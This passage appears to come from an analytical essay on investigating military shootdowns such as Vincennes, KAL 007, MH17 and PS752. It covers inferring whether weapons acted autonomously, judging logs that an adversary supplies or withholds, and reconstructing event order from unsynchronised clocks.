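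That unit accepted replies only from a band of distances, called a range gate, which the operator had set on the Bandar Abbas area and which did not follow the aircraft. Within about four minutes of take-off, the airliner's distance from the ship had fallen from 47 to 28 nautical miles, so a gate still set on the airfield could have missed it and picked up a signal from a fighter parked there. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried such a signal unusually far. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report, found this explanation plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source of the signal.

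Nobody found a comparable explanation for the reports that the aircraft was descending. They came mainly from one petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, who called out falling altitudes as the aircraft came within about 11 miles. His screen would have shown the altitude rising. The officer advising the captain on air threats had a screen that would have shown the same, but passed the reports on without checking them. The captain was watching large displays that could not show altitude in real time.

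Three other crew members supported the coordinator, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to assess whether stress had affected the crew's perception. Crist accepted their suggestion of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack rejects data that does not fit. This is a reasonable account of the error, but the tapes could not confirm it because they recorded only the data available on the coordinator's screen, not what he perceived.

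Fogarty's superiors also disagreed about whether the error mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information had determined the captain's decision. The timeline gives some support to both views. At about 06:51 Greenwich time, before anyone reported a descent, the captain told headquarters that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He did not fire when it reached that distance, however, and turned the firing key at 06:54:05, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending. Even with a second-by-second record, the two senior officers disagreed about what would have happened without the reports of a descent.

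Fogarty lacked the evidence that Iran could best supply, including the flight recorders, the wreckage and the passenger list. The United States requested it through diplomatic channels. Without the cockpit voice recorder, he could not establish whether the pilots had heard any of the warnings the Americans had sent, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Crowe nevertheless called the pilots' failure to monitor the international frequency and respond "significantly negligent". The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, found in its own inquiry that the pilots were properly qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly (ICAO, 1989).

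The public version of the US Department of Defense report also has gaps where an outside investigator would most want to look. One standing instruction, which made the airliner a suspect, told ships in the Gulf to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered its correction. He also wanted to change the test for labelling an aircraft as commercial, which could have cleared the airliner, but censors blacked out most of that test. It took four years for the public to learn that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired, which Crowe acknowledged on American television in 1992.

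### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators can struggle to find the cause of an incident even when everyone involved is on the same side. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

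Between August 2003 and April 2004, the board's task force heard from the Army's inspector general, the Air Force's friendly-fire investigators, Central Command, the National Security Agency and Raytheon, which makes the Patriot. One briefing covered a ban on moving data in or out of the war zone, but the board did not say publicly whether the ban had held back evidence. The board's full report is classified.

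The board could identify weaknesses more easily than causes. The first weakness was in identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers a coded query. The encrypted military version, Mode IV, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to misidentify a friend. If the system failed only once in a million queries, two million queries would produce about two failures. An engineer who ran a thousand tests on the equipment would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures.

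Poor communications added to the danger, and probably to the gaps in the record. Batteries did not routinely receive data from other air-defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, so it worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. But in Iraq they faced nine ballistic missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights. The software classified one of the two aircraft that Patriots shot down as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

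The British board of inquiry into the Tornado, which published its findings in 2004, also reached both firm and tentative conclusions. It established that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and that the battery's crew were working without their full communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado's transponder had not answered the battery's query.

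Later that decade, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory examined how the operators had performed, to complement the Army's official inquiry. It put friendly aircraft at 18% of all Patriot engagements in the war, which matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements. The other nine were Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those nine engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and called the ninth only a probable success.

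Even allies can disagree at first about which weapon fired. When three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait in March 2026, US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* reports that sources familiar with the early findings told the *Wall Street Journal* that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired all three missiles. Reuters could not verify this. All six crew members survived and Kuwait acknowledged the incident, so the usual reasons for concealment were weak.

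### The *Gettysburg* shootdown of 2024

A more recent US Navy investigation shows how Aegis and its data connections can mislead a crew. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels then attacking the strike group. The jet's two crew members ejected, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

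The Navy released a 152-page investigation almost a year later. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that the supposed missile now appeared as a friendly blue track. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators found that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF system had failed intermittently in several ways, including displaying out-of-date information and failing to match its replies with tracks from other sensors. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes them attributing this description to "multiple watchstanders", so some of the evidence about the system came from people who had used it. The operators on duty during the shootdown did not know the system was not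 working. The ship had also repeatedly lost Link 16, the datalink the force used to share its picture of the air. It had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead was also faulty.

A naval officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected ships across the fleet. Investigators with access to only one ship might have replaced a part and ended their investigation. The Navy could compare many ships, and it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. Red would not be able to compare Blue's boats in this way.

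Summaries can leave out as much as redactions do. The one-paragraph public account in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak checking among the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. A foreign government that relied on this paragraph would conclude that human error was the cause. The investigators held the captain responsible, but they also described his equipment as "deficient".

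### MH17

The people who shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 did not cooperate with investigators. The airliner broke up on 17 July 2014 over a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, and all 298 people aboard died. The separatists controlled the wreckage, and Dutch investigators could not begin recovering it until November. A separatist leader gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials within a week, but armed groups and governments don't always hand recorders over so quickly. The Soviet Union hid those of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 for years, and Iran kept those of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 for months.

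The Dutch Safety Board's October 2015 final report on the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 combined evidence from the flight recorders and the wreckage. The flight data showed no fault before the recording stopped. The cockpit voice recorder captured a burst of sound through several microphones in its last 20 milliseconds. The sound reached the microphones at slightly different times, which showed that the blast had occurred outside the aircraft, above and to the left of the cockpit. Investigators also recovered small steel fragments, some shaped like bow ties, from the wreckage and the bodies of the crew. These matched a warhead carried by the Buk, a Soviet-designed surface-to-air missile system.

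The launch site was harder to establish. The board used the damage and simulations of the missile's flight to calculate a launch area of about 320 square kilometres. Almaz-Antey, the Russian company that makes the Buk, agreed that a Buk had hit the aircraft but argued for a different launch site. Radar data might have shown where the missile came from, but a missile carries no transponder, so only primary radar, which picks up echoes from any object, could have detected it. Ukraine's nearest civil primary radars were out of service for maintenance, and Russia told the board that it had not kept its raw radar data.

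Open sources and intercepted telephone calls supplied much of the missing evidence. People in eastern Ukraine had posted photographs and videos of a Buk launcher moving along public roads. Volunteer researchers at Bellingcat, an investigative group, matched its dents and markings with those of a launcher filmed in a Russian military convoy weeks earlier. In 2018 a joint criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine concluded that the launcher belonged to a Russian air-defence brigade based in Kursk. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia for their part in the shootdown.

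None of this showed why the crew fired. The criminal investigators suspended their work in February 2023 without enough evidence to prosecute the crew or the people who gave them orders. The crew may well have mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft, but nobody outside Russia has examined the launcher's records or heard testimony from its operators. Fogarty had both kinds of evidence from the *Vincennes*, so he could at least investigate what the screen had shown.

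In 2026, investigators again used fragments and images to establish part of what happened in a strike. On 28 February, at the start of the American war with Iran, two missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran. Weapons analysts identified recovered fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Commercial satellite images showed that walls had separated the school from a neighbouring military compound by 2017.

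The mistake originated in American databases. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains that an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the one planners used to develop targets. Some staff had also expected Maven, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting software, to flag outdated intelligence. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation described these failures to Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Since the officials spoke anonymously about an internal inquiry, outsiders cannot check their account against Maven's records.

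### Inferring autonomy from the outside

If Blue suspects that Red's boat fired without a human decision, it has to work from the boat's behaviour and whatever hardware it can recover. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), which discusses how to enforce a possible treaty on autonomous weapons, argues that inspectors should look for evidence of use during and after combat, because a weapon's outward appearance may not reveal whether it is set to operate autonomously. An investigator trying to tell whether a machine's rule or a person's choice caused a weapon to fire faces the same problem.

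His first clue is reaction speed. If a weapon responds to an event far faster than a person could, software probably chose the response. People need roughly a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, and longer if they have to interpret it. A video camera running at 25 frames a second could time a response to within about 0.04 seconds, precisely enough to detect the difference. In the strait, Red's software took two seconds to fire, about as long as a sailor with a finger on the button might have taken, so the delay would not show whether software or a person fired.

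A very fast response is better evidence that software made the decision, but it can still mislead, because a commander may have chosen the target a minute earlier and left the software to fire at the right moment. Observers also have to know what the weapon was reacting to, or they will measure the wrong delay. Comparing several encounters would help, because a program's response times might vary much less than a person's.

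The size of a swarm is another clue, because a few operators could not steer hundreds of drones individually. A large swarm therefore suggests that software does much of the steering. Kallenborn concedes that the drones might be following preprogrammed satellite-navigation routes, which would automate navigation but leave the choice of target to a person. He suggests looking for drones that change their behaviour in response to events. If some turn towards a vehicle that arrived after take-off, they are not following a fixed route, although an operator could be directing that part of the swarm.

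Downed drones may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video, and specialists can trace their components or reverse-engineer their software. Kallenborn thinks a drone that could not receive remote commands would be strong evidence of autonomous operation. Investigators would still have to rule out that the drone was controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and so had no radio, or that it was flying to fixed coordinates.

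Kallenborn also argues that the absence of a specialized AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy, but that its presence would prove little because such chips can also help a human-controlled drone guide itself in the final approach. The claim about absence seems too strong. He notes that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming and that hobbyists have built automatic paintball turrets. A weapon also does not need a modern AI chip to home in on a radar, as the Harpy does. The absence of a chip would be stronger evidence if the drone had picked out a particular type of vehicle from a crowded camera image.

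Military drones are harder to examine than commercial ones. Investigators may already have reference copies of a commercial model's software and a list of its parts, but they usually lack these for a military model. The makers of a military drone may also have encrypted its memory or built in a device to destroy it. Kallenborn acknowledges both problems and treats forensics as one source of clues, to be combined with intercepted orders, official policies and evidence of how an army trains its operators.

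A dispute over Libya shows how difficult it is to establish whether a weapon acted autonomously in a particular attack. In March 2021, UN investigators alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence-industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone autonomously but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Investigators could confirm that capability by examining a captured Kargu-2, but to establish what happened in Libya, they would also need a record of the mode the attacking drone was in at the time.

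## Judging records that an adversary supplies or withholds

The owner of a weapon can often supply a record of the mode it was in, but can also change that record before anyone else sees it. Suppose Red salvages its boat's computer after the clash in the strait and sends Blue a copy of the log. The table lists five ways the copy could mislead Blue.

| Problem | Example | Check that might expose it | What the check costs |
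|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Red adds a radar lock-on that never happened | Examine the original drive, and compare the log with records Red did not control | Red has to give up the drive, and Blue may have to reveal its own recordings |
| Omission | Red deletes an officer's order to fire | Look for gaps in the numbering or the time, and for intercepted messages | Somebody must have been listening, and using the intercept tells Red which channel to change |
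| Selective excerpts | Red supplies the last ten seconds but not the hour before | Ask for the whole recording, including earlier patrols | A longer log reveals more about Red's sensors and tactics, which gives Red a reason to refuse |
| Altered times | Red moves its warning burst to after Blue's return fire | Compare the intervals between events that both sides recorded | Blue has to show Red its own log |
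| A true record with a false explanation | Red supplies its boat's real track and claims that Blue jammed its navigation | Find out whether other vessels nearby lost satellite navigation too | Investigators have to trace those vessels and persuade their crews to help |

If Red shifts every time in its log by three seconds, the shift looks like an ordinary clock offset. If Red shifts only the time of the burst, the interval between the lock-on and the burst changes, and Blue can compare that interval with its own log.

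Physical tests need the original equipment. *Authenticity Examinations of Audio Recordings* (1993), a paper on forensic audio, recommends examining the machine that made a tape, or another of the same model. Examiners can then make test recordings on the machine and compare the traces it leaves with anything suspicious on the tape. Copying a digital log leaves no splices or worn tape, so Blue would have to depend on outside records unless Red had deposited a hash of the log (a code that exposes later changes) before the dispute began.

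### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

The most thorough public test of an adversary's records took place ten years after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747. The aircraft left New York for Seoul on 31 August 1983 and stopped in Anchorage for fuel. It then strayed north of its route for more than five hours, crossing the Kamchatka Peninsula and Sakhalin Island, both Soviet territory. At 18:26:02 Greenwich time, a Soviet Su-15 fighter fired two missiles at it, and at least one hit. All 269 people aboard died, according to ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*.

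*The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992) shows from Soviet archives that the Soviet account changed within a week. On 1 September, Moscow told Washington and Tokyo that an unidentified aircraft without navigation lights had ignored its fighters and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. A second statement added that the fighters had fired tracer rounds, which glow in flight, as a warning. On 6 September, the day the United States had said it would publish a transcript of the Soviet pilots' conversations, the Soviet government acknowledged that an interceptor had carried out an order to "halt the flight". Moscow now called the flight an American spying mission, and told Washington that it had further proof but would not publish it "for reasons of secrecy".

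Soviet divers salvaged the flight recorders that autumn. The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data* dates the find to 20 October 1983 and reports that the Kremlin denied it for years. ICAO therefore had to write its first report in 1983 without them. The report's first hypothesis was that the crew had unknowingly flown almost the whole way on one compass heading. When the journalist Murray Sayle defended this explanation, a letter in The New York Review of Books called it an "extraordinary leap of faith", because the pilots would have had to miss so many warnings from their instruments. The letter also said that Sayle had ignored the possibility of a deliberate deviation.

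The recordings came out in stages after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1992 President Boris Yeltsin released documents that included a transcript of the last half-hour of radio communications. South Korean officials complained that they had wanted the recorder itself. The Moscow Times' *For Korea Black Box Apology* reported that soon afterwards in Seoul, Yeltsin opened an orange case and announced that he was handing over the black box. ICAO later explained that South Korea had in fact received the recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape. Russia gave ICAO the original tapes in Paris on 8 January 1993, under an agreement that described them as "original and unaltered" (quoted in ICAO, 1993).

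Since Moscow had hidden the tapes for nine years, ICAO checked whether anyone had altered them. France's air-accident investigation bureau, the BEA, did much of the technical work. The voice tape was a continuous loop, and ICAO found only one splice, the original join. Salt deposits along the edges were consistent with a period in seawater. The aircraft's electrical supply had also left a faint hum on the recording. Examiners confirmed that the hum's frequency stayed constant throughout, whereas a cut or insertion might have made it jump.

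The flight-data tape had four splices, and the last data lay between two of them. ICAO noted that such tapes often break near the reels in a violent impact, which could explain the suspicious splices. The tape held about 27 hours of recording, so the team compared earlier flights with their known details and checked the take-off and landing headings against runway directions. These comparisons showed that the recorder measured headings correctly, but they could not rule out tampering with the last flight's data, because a forger could have left the earlier flights alone.

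Outside recordings were better evidence that the record of the last flight was genuine. The crew's calls to Tokyo matched the tape kept by air traffic control there, and the flight-data recorder showed the crew pressing the transmit key at the right moments. Russia also supplied tapes from Soviet air-defence command centres. ICAO found that the pilots' radio calls on these tapes matched what Japanese and American listeners had monitored in 1983. That comparison covered calls between pilots and controllers, but not the conversations between command centres on the same tapes.

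Records kept in good faith can also have gaps. Minutes after the airliner's last garbled call, all channels on one of Japan's tapes went silent for 4 minutes and 1 second. Japan explained that an operator had probably stopped the recorder and rewound it to replay the call. If the same gap had appeared on a Soviet tape, many people would have assumed that someone had deleted part of it.

The inquiry took about six months. Investigators visited four countries and interviewed three of the divers. Korean Air hosted a simulation of the flight at its facilities in Seoul, and six governments contributed money or help. The United States also gave the team a transcript of Soviet pilots' radio calls from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Sharing such material was probably easier in 1993 than during the Cold War.

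The recorders settled the main argument about the route by showing that the airliner had held a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees from three minutes after take-off until the attack. It held that heading so accurately that only the autopilot could have done it. The crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or set it to follow the navigation system when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 nautical miles off its route, too far for that system to take over, but ICAO did not establish which. It found no sign that the crew knew they were off course. However, the voice tape held only the last 33 minutes, and later sound had overwritten anything they said when they set the autopilot.

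The new evidence also contradicted the Soviet statements of 1983. According to ICAO's report on the transcripts, the fighter pilot told his controllers eight minutes before the missile hit that the target's navigation lights and flashing beacon were on. Nobody had tried to reach the airliner on the distress frequency. In a 1991 interview with the newspaper *Izvestia*, the pilot said he had fired more than 200 armour-piercing rounds because his aircraft carried no tracers. ICAO could not interview him, but Russian officials confirmed that the published articles were authentic.

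Soviet commanders assumed they were following an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. They took the airliner's climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet for an evasive manoeuvre, but air traffic control had cleared it. Likewise, the airliner did fly over military bases, but the charge that it was spying was false.

ICAO still could not determine whether the airliner was inside Soviet airspace when the missile hit. Soviet radar plots showed the airliner covering about 14 nautical miles in one minute, or 840 knots, while the flight data gave about half that speed. The discrepancy could have come from carelessness rather than dishonesty, but either way the plots were too inconsistent to fix the airliner's position. ICAO also could not determine how far away the fighter was when it flashed its lights and fired its cannon, so it is unclear whether the airliner's crew could have seen either warning.

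Russia's own report, published in 1993, dropped the spying charge, but "much distortion remains", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007*.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces and waited for a counterattack. A little over four hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The next day, Canada announced that several sources pointed to an Iranian missile, as Foreign Minister Marc Garneau recalled in *Remarks* (2021). Iran denied this for days, then admitted that a Revolutionary Guards unit had fired two missiles by mistake, RFE/RL reported.

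International rules put the country where an aircraft crashes in charge of the safety investigation, so Iranian officials investigated a shootdown by Iran's own forces. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused Iran of bulldozing the crash site before investigators arrived. Iran took the flight recorders to the BEA in Paris, which had also examined KAL 007's tapes. According to EurAsian Times, the decoding was due to start on 20 July 2020, more than six months after the crash. The recorders could show what had happened to the airliner, but not what the missile operator had seen or what his commanders had told him.

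Outsiders depended on Iran's reports to explain why the missile unit fired on Flight PS752. The first, in July 2020, blamed a 107-degree error in the alignment of the unit's radar, which "initiated a hazard chain" (quoted by DW). The operator then breached procedure by firing without confirmation from his coordination centre, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). Janes (2020) noticed that the report gave the airliner's false bearing as 56 degrees on a map but 52 degrees in the text. A discrepancy that small could easily be a slip, but without the unit's log nobody outside Iran could tell which figure was right.

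A Canadian forensic team compared Iran's account with public evidence and classified intelligence. The table gives the main results from Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which uses a later Iranian figure of 105 degrees for the misalignment.

| Iran's account | The Canadian team's assessment |
|---|---|
| The unit's radar was misaligned by 105 degrees | Consistent with the weapon's specifications, but the team could not confirm the cause |
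| The crew had moved the unit 100 metres at 04:54, then left it on standby until 06:07 | Unsubstantiated and questionable, because the unit was probably operating throughout the alert |
| The operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target | Likely |
| He fired without approval | The team knew of nothing that contradicted this |
| He had lost contact with his command | Overloaded communications could explain this, and there was no evidence of jamming |

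The misalignment would have made an aircraft taking off from the airport, south-east of the unit, seem to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. But four other airliners had taken off on similar paths between 04:54 and PS752's departure at 06:12. If the unit was already operating, they should also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator would have had to ask his command about each of them, and the command should have noticed the error. Iran's claim that the unit was on standby until 06:07 would explain why nobody did. The claim could be checked against a log of when the unit was switched on, but Iran did not publish one.

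According to Global Affairs Canada, Iran also gave no information about how the operator had tried to identify the airliner, and treated his commanders' role as outside the scope of its final report. The Canadian team was not neutral either, since its government was seeking reparations for the victims. Outsiders also can't check the team's classified sources. However, the team supported Iran's account on some important points and found no evidence that the attack was premeditated.

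### When silence is evidence

Economists have studied a similar problem in financial markets, where investors must interpret a company's silence. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can be as damaging as a confession. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning, which applies to Red as follows. Suppose everyone knows that Red's log survived. If the log clears Red completely, Red will publish it, so Blue can rule out that log whenever Red stays silent. A Red with the second-best log would then look worse by staying silent than by publishing, so it publishes too. The same reasoning applies to each worse log in turn, until only the worst is worth hiding.

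The argument assumes that Red loses nothing by publishing and cannot publish a forgery. An auditor can vouch for a company's figures, and the BEA played a similar role for KAL 007's tapes, but no such body had a right to inspect the Iranian missile unit's records.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explained why managers might still keep bad news to themselves. In its model, a manager may have no information and no way to prove it, so investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Similarly, Red may be withholding its log, or the log may have sunk in the strait.

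Suppose Blue thinks there is a 75% chance that Red has the log. The log could score anywhere from 0, which puts all the blame on Red, to 100, which clears it, and every score is equally likely. If Red stays silent, Blue assigns it the average score it would expect given that silence. Red will then publish any log that scores above about 33 and hide the rest. Out of 100 cases, Red has no log in 25 and a log scoring below 33 in another 25. The cases without a log average 50 and the hidden logs average about 17, so Blue assigns a silent Red a score of about 33. If Red's log scores 20, Red therefore does better by hiding it.

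On a scale from 0 to 1, the cut-off is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p, where p is the probability that Red has the log. As p approaches 1, the cut-off falls to zero and Grossman and Milgrom's result holds again. Blue can therefore make Red's silence more damaging by proving that the log survived, for example with photographs of Red's divers bringing up the computer. Soviet officials maintained uncertainty about whether they had KAL 007's recorders by denying it. Russia's statement that it had not kept its raw radar data on MH17 had the same effect, whether or not it was true.

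The possibility of a leak makes silence harder to interpret. Schaefer (2022) added leaks to Dye's model and found that they give managers reasons both to disclose and to stay silent. A manager who expects a leak has less chance of hiding bad news, but if no leak comes, investors think better of the company, which makes silence more rewarding. Managers who care mainly about the long term also feel less pressure to disclose early, because they can wait until after a leak. Iran's first denials and later admission fit this pattern of delayed disclosure, although they do not show why Iran changed its account.

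Military secrecy is a second innocent reason to withhold records. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, examined companies that can be harmed by disclosing information, for instance because a rival could use it. A log showing how far away Red's sensors detected Blue's boat would be valuable to Blue even if it cleared Red of blame, so Red might reasonably prefer being suspected to releasing it.

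How much a refusal to share records should count as evidence of guilt depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose Blue begins with even odds that Red ordered the attack. Suppose also that a guilty state withholds its log 90% of the time, and an innocent one 60% of the time because it has secrets to protect. In 200 such incidents, half of them deliberate, 90 guilty states and 60 innocent ones would withhold their logs. A refusal therefore raises the probability of guilt only from 50% to 90/150, or 60%, which would be a weak basis for reprisals.

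Blue also cannot strengthen its case much by asking again, because a single secrecy rule could account for every refusal. In that case, the last three of four refusals would add no evidence, and Blue would be wrong to treat all four as independent and calculate an 84% probability of guilt.

Punishing concealment may not produce more disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who has to pay damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of being caught made the seller disclose less often. The result may not carry over to states, since no court could award Blue damages.

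Refusing to answer a narrow question can be stronger evidence than withholding a whole log. Global Affairs Canada could not establish whether Iran's military had passed civilian radar data to the missile unit before the unit fired on PS752. Iran could probably have answered yes or no without revealing much about its weapons. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the military had failed to pass on the data, and that it would refuse to answer 90% of the time if it had failed and 10% of the time if it hadn't. A refusal would then raise the probability of failure to 90%.

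## Reconstructing an exchange from incomplete logs

Two logs may not show who fired first, even if both are complete and genuine. Suppose two armed patrol vessels, A and B, meet 1.5 kilometres apart, and both governments later hand over such logs. A illuminates B (points its fire-control radar at it) and fires its gun a second later. At about the same moment, B launches a missile. Together, the logs contain five entries, timed in seconds past the minute on each vessel's own clock.

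| Event | A's clock | B's clock |
|---|---|---|
| A illuminates B | 10.00 | |
| B detects the illumination | | 12.30 |
| A fires | 11.00 | |
| B launches | | 13.10 |
| A detects B's launch | 11.40 | |

B has no entry for A's shot because it does not record gunfire. A detected B's launch 0.40 seconds after firing, so B must have launched by then. But the launch time in B's log is 2.10 seconds later than the firing time in A's log. Most of that gap must come from a difference between the clocks.

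### Estimating the clock offset

Computers on the internet face a similar problem when they set their clocks by exchanging messages that take an unknown time to arrive. Mills (2010), in *NTPv4 Specification*, describes the standard solution. One computer sends a request at time T1. The other receives it at T2 and replies at T3, both by its own clock. The first computer receives the reply at T4. The clock offset θ and the round-trip delay δ are then

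θ = ½[(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

δ = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

In the encounter, A's radar beam takes the place of the request and B's launch takes the place of the reply:

θ = ½[(12.30 − 10.00) + (13.10 − 11.40)] = ½(2.30 + 1.70) = 2.00 seconds

δ = (11.40 − 10.00) − (13.10 − 12.30) = 1.40 − 0.80 = 0.60 seconds

B's clock is therefore about two seconds ahead of A's. The 0.60 seconds is the sum of two delays, from A's illumination to B's log entry, and from B's launch to A's log entry. A radar beam crosses 1.5 kilometres in about five microseconds, so almost all of this delay occurs inside the equipment. B's receiver has to recognise the signal as coming from a fire-control radar, and A's sensors have to pick out a missile from the background.

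The formula gives the exact offset only if the two delays are equal. If B logged the illumination instantly and A took the whole 0.60 seconds to log the launch, the offset is 2.30 seconds. If A logged the launch instantly, the offset is 1.70 seconds. The estimate of 2.00 seconds can therefore be wrong by up to 0.30 seconds in either direction, which is half the round-trip delay.

Subtracting the offset from 13.10 puts B's launch between 10.80 and 11.40 on A's clock, with a midpoint of 11.10. A fired at 11.00, so B could have launched up to 0.20 seconds before A fired or up to 0.40 seconds after.

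The same limits can be derived without the formula. B could not have detected the illumination before 10.00, and by its own clock it launched 0.80 seconds after detection, so it launched no earlier than 10.80. A detected the launch at 11.40, so B launched no later than that.

One third of the range lies before A's shot. This would mean a one-in-three chance that B fired first only if every offset between 1.70 and 2.30 seconds were equally likely, and nothing in the logs supports that assumption.

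More message exchanges may not reveal the offset between two clocks. In *Fundamental Limits on Synchronizing Clocks Over Networks*, Freris, Graham and Kumar (2011) proved that even an infinite number of messages, with perfect timestamps and constant delays, would not be enough. From those messages, an investigator could calculate how fast one clock runs relative to the other and the sum of the delays in the two directions, but not each delay separately. To find the offset, the investigator also has to know one of the delays or how they are related, for example that they are equal.

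Real delays vary, so the investigator has another way to narrow the range. For example, suppose A's radar swept across B a few seconds before the encounter, and B's entry for the sweep is 2.05 seconds later than A's. B could not have detected the sweep before it happened, so the offset is at most 2.05 seconds. So B launched no earlier than 11.05, after A's shot.

The sweep has to be recent because clocks drift. In an example from Mills, two clocks differ in speed by 100 parts per million. At that rate the offset would change by only 0.14 milliseconds during the 1.40-second encounter, but by 0.36 seconds in an hour, which is more than the error the investigator is trying to reduce.

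The investigator must also match the right events. In the internet protocol, each reply includes a copy of T1, so a computer can discard a reply that does not belong to its latest request. B's log entry has no such label. If A had also illuminated B briefly at 9.40, the entry at 12.30 could refer to either illumination, and B could have launched as early as 10.20.

If both vessels had kept their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, as American brokers must, the range of possible times for B's launch would have been at most 0.20 seconds wide.

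### What A could conclude alone

A's own log gives the exact order of A's actions but only a limit on when B acted. It shows that B launched before 11.40. If A assumes that the illumination prompted the launch, B also launched after 10.00, which leaves a range of 1.40 seconds. With both logs, A can narrow the range to 0.60 seconds using only one figure from B's log, the 0.80 seconds between detection and launch.

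The 11.40 entry in A's log records when A detected B's launch, not when B launched. Because the log lists A's own shot at 11.00, a hasty reader would conclude that A fired first. B's log, read alone, could instead make B look like the aggressor, because it shows B launching a missile at a vessel that had only pointed a radar at B.

A can estimate B's launch time more precisely by measuring the delay in its own detector. If A's engineers film test launches and find that the detector always logs them 0.10 to 0.20 seconds late, B must have launched between 11.20 and 11.30. A would know from its own log that it had fired first. This meets one of the conditions that Freris and colleagues identified, because A now knows one of the two delays to within a tenth of a second. The result depends on whether B's missile is as easy to detect as the test missiles. If its exhaust is dimmer, the detector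 might take 0.50 seconds, and B would have launched at 10.90, before A fired.

### Ordering events without clocks

The order of some events does not depend on clocks at all. B cannot have detected the illumination before A switched on its radar, whatever the logs give as the times. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, turned this idea into a definition for networks of computers. One event "happened before" another if any of these conditions holds:

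1. Both events occurred in the same process, such as one computer, and the first came earlier in that process.
2. The first event was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from the first event to the second.

Lamport called two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. The term means only that no recorded chain connects them, so concurrent events can occur at different times.

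If each vessel counts as one process, the illumination happened before B detected it, B detected it before launching, and B launched before A detected the launch. A's shot happened after the illumination and before A detected the launch. But no chain of events connects A's shot and B's launch in either direction, so the two are concurrent.

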